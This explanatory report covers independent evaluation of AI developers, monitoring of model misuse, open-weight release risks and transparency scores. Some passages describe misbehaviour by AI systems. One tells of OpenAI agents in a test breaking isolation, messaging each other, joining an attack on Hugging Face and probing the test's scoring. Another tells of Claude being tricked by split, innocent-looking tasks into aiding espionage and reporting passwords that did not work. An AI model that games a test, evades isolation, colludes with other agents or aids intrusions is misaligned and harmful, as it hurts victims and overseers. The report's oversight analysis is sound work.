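Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

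At more than 50 working days, the time comfortably meets AL3 on the access scale. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, which goes well beyond the information AL1 requires. Model access is harder to rate, because METR would have learned little about the speed of Anthropic's research from activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and no single level describes this assessment well.

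The assurance scale fits METR's study better. The study resembles AAL-2 because METR examined Anthropic as a company rather than one model, and could compare what staff told it with internal records. But the study covered only one kind of risk, and a full AAL-2 audit would also need to examine others, such as misuse and theft. The study also depended on Anthropic's data.

#### The private risk report

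METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

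METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was, so an outsider with only the public version couldn't have known either.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

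#### What readers could check

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the results of the wider study, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

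Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts, who couldn't see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies accelerate too, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. The second reason is more than commercial self-interest if rapid progress is itself a risk. But it applies to almost any evidence about how Anthropic achieved the speed-up,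 so similar assessments in future will probably be hard to check too.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face could study what happened on its own systems, but OpenAI had the records of the agents' messages to each other and their reasons for acting.

OpenAI allowed two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. It first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

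METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. To read all the messages and files during their six days on site, the three investigators would each have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day.

They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also admitted that researchers lacked good methods for understanding what many AI agents working together are trying to do.

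These limits affect some conclusions more than others. Investigators can count messages fairly reliably if the logs are complete. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. This claim about motive depends on interpreting the messages, and a poor summary by an AI agent could mislead the investigators, so the finding is best treated as preliminary.

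Even so, the investigation produced information that no API test could have. With more time or staff, the investigators could have checked a larger share of the AI agents' work themselves.

### Review before an open-weight release

Because a developer can't withdraw published weights, review before release can matter more for an open-weight model than for one behind an API.

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It then asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the work. According to the gpt-oss model card, the reviewers received an early draft of the risk assessment, unpublished details of the data and methods, and an hour to question the researchers who wrote the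 assessment.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it updated an outdated virology test and added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that didn't overlap with the training data. It also clarified its assumptions about how much money and skill an attacker would have.

The reviewers checked OpenAI's method but didn't repeat the fine-tuning. On the access scale, they had some AL2 information without the matching model access. They could notice an outdated test, but couldn't tell whether better training would have revealed an ability that OpenAI's training didn't. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for open-weight models, because users will be able to make the same changes. The reviewers' advice still improved an assessment that OpenAI used before an irreversible decision.

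CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 too late to affect their release. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but the test was incomplete. A developer that wanted a thorough review could provide a suitable private copy weeks earlier and let the evaluators fine-tune it.

### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, giving evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord. Each signatory promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and promising to work with an evaluator is a much weaker commitment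 than promising one employee-like access.

#### Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to those used by Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

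Anthropic also uses evaluators with less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the system.

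McCandlish explained that METR's November study of research speed had begun well before this pledge and was separate from the embedded programme.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models could subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

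The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms. The details for Apollo come mostly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article that quotes Apollo's announcement at length, and those for Transluce from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
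| Access | Broadly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff, others after involving OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers |
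| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | Report on released models only |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's arrangements don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work will be narrower in scope than METR proposed. The newsletter points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks are one of the main reasons for having an embedded evaluator.

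In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on assessors' conversations with staff and their lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Employees can point out problems that an outsider would never think to ask about. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans to give Transluce broader access in a second assessment, which will last about eight weeks in early 2027.

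Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, at least on paper. A published report from the embedded METR team that noted anything Anthropic withheld would be better evidence of how the access works in practice.

### Objections and proposed remedies

The most basic weakness of granted access is that the company can refuse it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, rarely publish the terms, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator who pushes too hard may not be invited back. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

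Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for an undemanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation for auditors and a body to supervise them, similar to the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. These measures would improve audits but would not require companies to commission them. To encourage companies to do so, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. Laws that require developers to give auditors access would go further.

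#### Payment and conflicts of interest

An evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its November study, and Transluce is accepting none for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, even if its staff are competent.

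Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want new ways of paying for audits. The nonprofits protect their independence by refusing payment, but someone else has to fund them. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that evaluators need a viable business model. Donations may not be enough if the number of audits grows quickly.

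#### What evaluators may publish

A company could give evaluators access and then keep their worst findings private. OpenAI's terms with Apollo forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and no document records it, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

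Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If it found serious deception only in an unreleased model, the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it will receive the unredacted version. This makes it harder for managers to suppress a problem, provided the committee is willing to act against them.

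Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is easier to justify when evaluators discover a reliable way around a model's safeguards, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that the company broke its own safety policy.

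The best remedy available now is for evaluators to publish the limits on their work. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. Transluce will list the access it requested and OpenAI's decisions. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they can judge how much to rely on the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

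Formal access terms may not be enough if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, which could make interviews less useful even when OpenAI permits them.

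#### Leaks of trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that even log probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, while someone with activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally pass on what they have learned. A leaked list of weaknesses in a model's filters would help criminals as well as competitors.

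Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely and think existing methods can reduce the risk. Evaluators can run white-box tests through a special API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work on site. Companies can issue accounts that expire automatically and can log which files each evaluator opens, as other industries already do to protect sensitive documents. Secure hardware could in theory let evaluators run tests without seeing the underlying data, but it is still inefficient for large-scale computations.

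These protections weaken the case for keeping METR out of a company's systems, but they don't make sensitive evidence publishable, so they don't weaken Anthropic's case for redacting METR's report. Deeper access also doesn't fix weak tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much about a model outside the settings in which evaluators tested it.

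## Monitoring use and correcting faults after release

Some misuse becomes visible only across thousands of requests, so testers are unlikely to find it before release. Whether anyone finds and stops it later depends on who keeps records of how people use the model and who can change the model or cut off access.

### An espionage campaign behind an API

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

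The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. At its peak, the software sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type. This sustained activity eventually exposed the group.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its filters for cyber misuse, which it could do for every customer at once. But it could see only what the group did with Claude. Claude's output could also make the attack look more successful than it was, because it sometimes included reports of obtaining passwords that didn't work.

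Outsiders could verify very little of Anthropic's account of the attacks. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. A victim could check Anthropic's warning against its own network records. Everyone else had to trust Anthropic on the number of break-ins, the link to the Chinese state, and the estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

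Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives outsiders more to check. It lists web domains, a network address and two app package names for a network of fake dating apps. It also describes a Russian espionage campaign that spread malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and points to a separate Microsoft report on the same method. Such evidence can help confirm that an operation existed, but outsiders would generally need Anthropic's logs or the operators' records to confirm that the operators used Claude.

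Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but one group can hold many accounts, and the figure leaves out everyone Anthropic missed.

### The same campaign with downloaded weights

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer would have had less control over it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists four things a developer can do behind an API but not after publishing the weights: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down.

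The first signal would probably have come from a victim who noticed an intruder. The group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, so the traces it left might not have shown that an AI model was involved, let alone which one. If police had seized the servers, they could have tried to identify the published model the group had used. Tse and colleagues describe methods for this, including watermarks hidden in the weights, but a determined user can defeat them. A watermark would identify only the model, so the police would still have to find out who had been running it.

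Nobody would have held a complete record of the campaign, so a public account would have had to combine evidence from many victims.

Faults are also harder to correct after an open-weight release. OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for everyone, but as Casper and colleagues point out, it could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b. It can publish a safer version, but how much that helps depends on the fault. If hosts and businesses that account for 90% of a model's use install a fix for dangerous advice about weedkillers, the fix protects roughly 90% of the customers who would have received that advice. A fix that stops the model from helping hackers could have almost no benefit, because hackers can keep using the old version.

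The lack of central control also helps people defend their systems. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the data company Neo4j, says that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026 because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. Defenders who already have the weights don't need to persuade a company that their questions about hacking are legitimate.

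### An open-weight model on a commercial host

A group that lacks the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3 might buy access from a host. The host would have the group's account and payment details, and perhaps logs of its requests. It could detect the rapid activity, close the account and add a filter, much as Anthropic did. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, would learn of this only if the host told it.

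The group could also divide its requests among the seven providers that first offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter. If it sent each provider a seventh of the requests, none would see the whole pattern, and some might see only harmless-looking tasks. A provider that banned the group would lose a customer, and the group could still use the same model elsewhere.

Some companies that host their own open-weight models apparently keep detailed logs. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi saved its users' full requests and the responses, then replayed them through Claude to make training data. It also alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, Kimi's customers were sometimes using a closed model when they thought they were using an open-weight one.

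An outsider could have tested for this kind of substitution by comparing Moonshot's service with a downloaded copy of Kimi. The comparison wouldn't have shown what Moonshot did with the conversations, which Anthropic says Moonshot also used for training. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records of requests from accounts it linked to Moonshot.

### The claim that Chinese firms copied Claude

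Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from doing it with Claude, and the company doesn't offer Claude in China.

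The figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic published an example prompt, a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, and acknowledged that it might look harmless. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, a pattern that no one could have recognised from a single conversation.

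Linking the accounts to particular companies was a separate problem, because the traffic came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says it used internet addresses, payment patterns and other request data to identify who was behind each campaign. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and matched data from other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, it also compared their timing with the company's public product plans.

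Outsiders could read those product plans and profiles, but not the request data that Anthropic matched them to. Anthropic said that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms, but it didn't name the companies. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek earlier that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. This makes a broader pattern more plausible, but doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures or its attribution of particular accounts.

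Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for US controls on chip exports, which it already supported. The allegations may still be true, but this interest is a good reason to let an independent auditor examine the logs. The auditor could check a sample of the attributions without publishing customers' data.

The figures for Alibaba show why such a check would be useful. In a letter described in The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic reported nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June 2026. Its September report gives more than 151 million for May to July. If the letter covered all of June, July's traffic can't explain the difference, because even at the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, July would add at most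 93 million, for a total of 122 million. Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter, or changed how it counted.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations as groundless and described distillation as common practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Calling distillation common practice doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts. In July, researchers had also pointed to a lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot distilled American models to make Kimi K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Published weights couldn't settle whether Moonshot had done so, just as they couldn't settle the question for DeepSeek's models.

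### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. The US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

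The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new filter in place for all users. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic notifies users when this happens and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so programmers can see some of these mistaken blocks.

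Anyone with an account could confirm that Fable 5 had disappeared and come back, but the reasons were harder to check. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, in which Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic later said that CAISI, a government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The announcement gives only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, without the test results.

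Anthropic also claimed that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Outsiders could test this on a downloaded copy of Kimi if they had the prompts the Amazon researchers used and the software those researchers examined, but Anthropic's announcement contains neither. If the claim is true, the suspension removed this ability from Fable 5's customers but left it available to anyone with Kimi's weights.

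A company with this much control over a model can also use that control without telling customers. In the week of the launch, Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on Fable 5's capabilities after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

### What outsiders can count

Researchers who want to know how widely people use an open-weight model have three main kinds of public figures. None of them counts users.

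| Measure | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from one site | Repeated and automated downloads; people who never run the model | One copy can serve many people; others get the files elsewhere |
| Public derivative models | Near-identical copies; versions nobody uses | Companies keep many modified versions private |
| Traffic through hosts | Automated agents can send huge numbers of requests; a host may substitute another model | Leaves out people running their own copies and hosts that publish no figures |

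When Casper and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. A software company whose automated tests download the model afresh 100 times a day could add 3,000 downloads a month. A thousand such companies would account for 3 million, however few people used their products. But a host could download the model once and serve 100,000 customers.

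Downloads can show that interest in a model is rising, provided the site counts them the same way throughout, but not whether people use the model to write software or to plan attacks.

Derivative models reveal a little more, because their names and descriptions often state their purpose. To support their claim that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards, Casper and colleagues link to Hugging Face searches for words such as "uncensored". Such searches miss models with misleading names and models that nobody has uploaded. Researchers can also compare weights to identify which model a derivative came from, and Tse and colleagues mention a project to map public models in a searchable atlas. Neither method measures how much harm a derivative does, and a single widely shared one could do more harm than thousands that nobody runs. People who make synthetic child sexual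 abuse material most often use modified open-weight image generators, according to research cited by Casper and colleagues.

Hosted traffic is the closest measure of actual use because it consists of what people send to a model and receive from it. OpenRouter's figures, for example, cover many models and hosts. However, if Anthropic's allegations about Moonshot are correct, Claude answered some requests that customers would have attributed to Kimi.

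### What Concordia AI and Z.ai propose

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026. The framework puts much of the work before release because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model as an attacker would and judge the risk by the most dangerous version they can produce. The model would then fall into one of three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even if people remove its safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays unpublished unless it passes a later evaluation. The limits on dangerous capabilities should be stricter than for an API-only model, because the developer can't rely on filters or bans once the weights are public.

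Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gradually. Approved security partners tested it first, then Z.ai widened access and offered an API, and only later published the weights. During the API stage, a developer can study real use, correct faults for all users and still decide not to publish the weights. This stage won't reveal much about patient attackers, who can wait for the weights.

Once a model is released, the framework relies heavily on other organisations. It suggests that developers watch for abuse of similar closed models, monitor public derivatives and share warnings about incidents. Under the framework, identity checks and usage monitoring would shift to download platforms and the companies that deploy the model.

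#### Could platforms do this?

Download platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope could carry out some of these tasks by checking the identity of people who want a yellow model and removing derivatives that are openly advertised as having disabled safeguards. A simple search already finds many of those derivatives. The drawback of removing them is that security researchers may want a model that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks.

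Identity checks would work only while every downloader kept the files private. One approved person could upload an unrestricted copy to another site, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions often disappear when people re-upload modified models. A platform also can't monitor what people do with the files after downloading them.

#### Could hosts?

Hosts are much better placed to monitor use, since every request passes through their servers. They could check customers' identities, run filters and close accounts, as Anthropic does. The size of frontier models makes these controls more useful. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, so many potential attackers would need a host or rented servers. Rented servers would weaken these controls, because the company renting them out might know who was paying but not see the prompts.

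The main difficulty is getting all the hosts to take part. Unless laws or contracts required every host to demand identity documents and block more requests, those that did could lose customers to those that didn't. Attackers would look for the least careful host. Anthropic describes similar behaviour among people trying to copy closed models. It says Z.ai's staff gave up on extracting cyber abilities from Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

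That allegation, if true, also weakens the proposal to infer misuse of open models from abuse of closed ones. People who expect a closed developer to catch them may go straight to an open model, so their activity would never appear in the closed developer's logs.

Sharing warnings is more practical, and Anthropic already shares information with other AI companies and cloud providers. But covering the leading open-weight models would require including Chinese developers. Anthropic accuses one of them, Z.ai, of more than 3.4 million unauthorised exchanges over 17 days, so the two companies seem unlikely to trust each other with details of their detection methods. They might still agree to share narrower information, such as the addresses of servers used in an attack.

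If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework includes no way to withdraw it. Platforms could delete it and hosts could stop serving it, which would make it harder to get. Tse and colleagues also leave open who should be responsible when someone modifies a released model to cause harm.

### The privacy objection to central monitoring

A host that can detect misuse can also read what ordinary customers write. Anthropic's September report describes a Moonshot customer who loaded surveillance footage from Chengdu into what they thought was Kimi, and an engineer whose requests exposed passwords from several Chinese companies. Neither had chosen to send anything to Anthropic, which says it could read their requests because Moonshot had forwarded them.

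Even an accurate monitoring system would flag many innocent people, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a host handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be dangerous. Employees or another AI system would then have to examine these private conversations to find the dangerous ones.

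Running an open-weight model locally avoids this. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, which Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of open weights. It can also keep its own logs and look for misuse by its staff. If it uses an outside host, it loses much of that protection even if the weights are public, as the allegations about Xiaomi's saved conversations show.

Hosts could reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by quickly deleting conversations that no filter flags. But the espionage group and the alleged distillers both sent requests that looked harmless individually. A host that had deleted the earlier requests would find it harder to recognise the pattern, or to work out afterwards which organisations an attacker had targeted.

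## What developers publish about safety

Outsiders can't read a company's logs or watch it train a model, so they learn much of what they know about both from documents the developer chooses to publish. The main document for a single model is the system card (some developers call it a model card), which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many companies also publish a safety framework, which explains what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

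A few open-weight developers publish far more about safety than their rivals, but the best-known open-weight developers publish less than the leading closed companies.

### How the Transparency Index works

The most detailed comparison comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities, who have scored AI companies since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the company's flagship model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what effects it has.

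Each indicator is a question with written criteria and an example of a satisfactory answer. Topics include the size of the training data, electricity use, rewards for people who report flaws, protection for whistleblowers, and whether the developer tested the model's risks before releasing it and published the results at release. A company gets the point for answering, even if the answer reflects badly on it. For example, a company that discloses very high electricity use gets the same point as one that discloses modest use.

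The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports. They scored 13 companies, seven of which had submitted one. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to help search and checking everything the agents found. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into taking part.

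The average score on the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

### Scores of open and closed developers

Wan and colleagues found that companies with open flagship models tend to be more transparent, but transparency scores vary widely among the five companies in this group. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

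The table shows how much the result depends on a few companies. Its averages are calculated from the group averages and individual scores in the paper, so rounding could put them off by about a point.

| Companies compared | Open developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50 | 35 |
| All except IBM | 39 | 35 |
| All, with Mistral counted as open | 45 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba against Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI | 30 | 40 |

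IBM accounts for most of the open developers' lead. Mistral has published the weights of many models but isn't in the open group, presumably because its flagship at the time was closed. Moving it to the open group halves the gap. Among the large developers in the last row, the closed companies disclose more. With so few companies, none of these differences is strong evidence of a general rule.

A company's transparency seems to depend more on who its customers are than on how it releases its models. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon focus on business customers, and Wan and colleagues found this group consistently more transparent than companies that sell to consumers or to both. A bank may ask for documentation before it signs a contract to build a model into its systems, although the Index doesn't test that explanation.

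Meta's record is also evidence against a simple link between releasing weights and disclosing more. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of the Index, Meta was the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025, although the Index classed it as an open developer both times.

The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

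### What companies disclose least

Companies are most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use the finished model, and its effect on the economy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that the 13 companies share little or nothing about the environmental impact of their models.

The researcher who found a model giving dangerous advice about weedkillers can't learn from this where the model learned the advice or how many people have received it. She couldn't find out from the weights either, and most developers of notable models also withhold their training code.

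An open-weight developer may not have usage figures for its model. One indicator covers the split between consumer and business use, but only across the channels for which the developer has data. A company could report this split accurately for its own small API while most of the model's users ran downloaded copies.

Companies are more willing to publish test results. Most flagship models go through a wide range of evaluations, but developers often describe their methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorised answers.

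### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the two editions asked different questions about different companies.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Indicators | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Public material gathered by the researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies |
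| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Revised 100 | Seven company reports, with the rest gathered by the researchers |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. Companies could use their reports to publish information they had never disclosed before, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, so that disclosures would be useful, and added others to keep up with changes in the industry. New indicators cover the overlap between training data and tests, the cost of building the model and the company's organisational chart. Stanford University (2025) tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind when they compare the averages.

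Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI first appeared in the Index in 2025, with an average score of about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall from 2024. Some companies from 2024 had also left the Index, so even the adjusted average is not fully comparable with the 2024 one.

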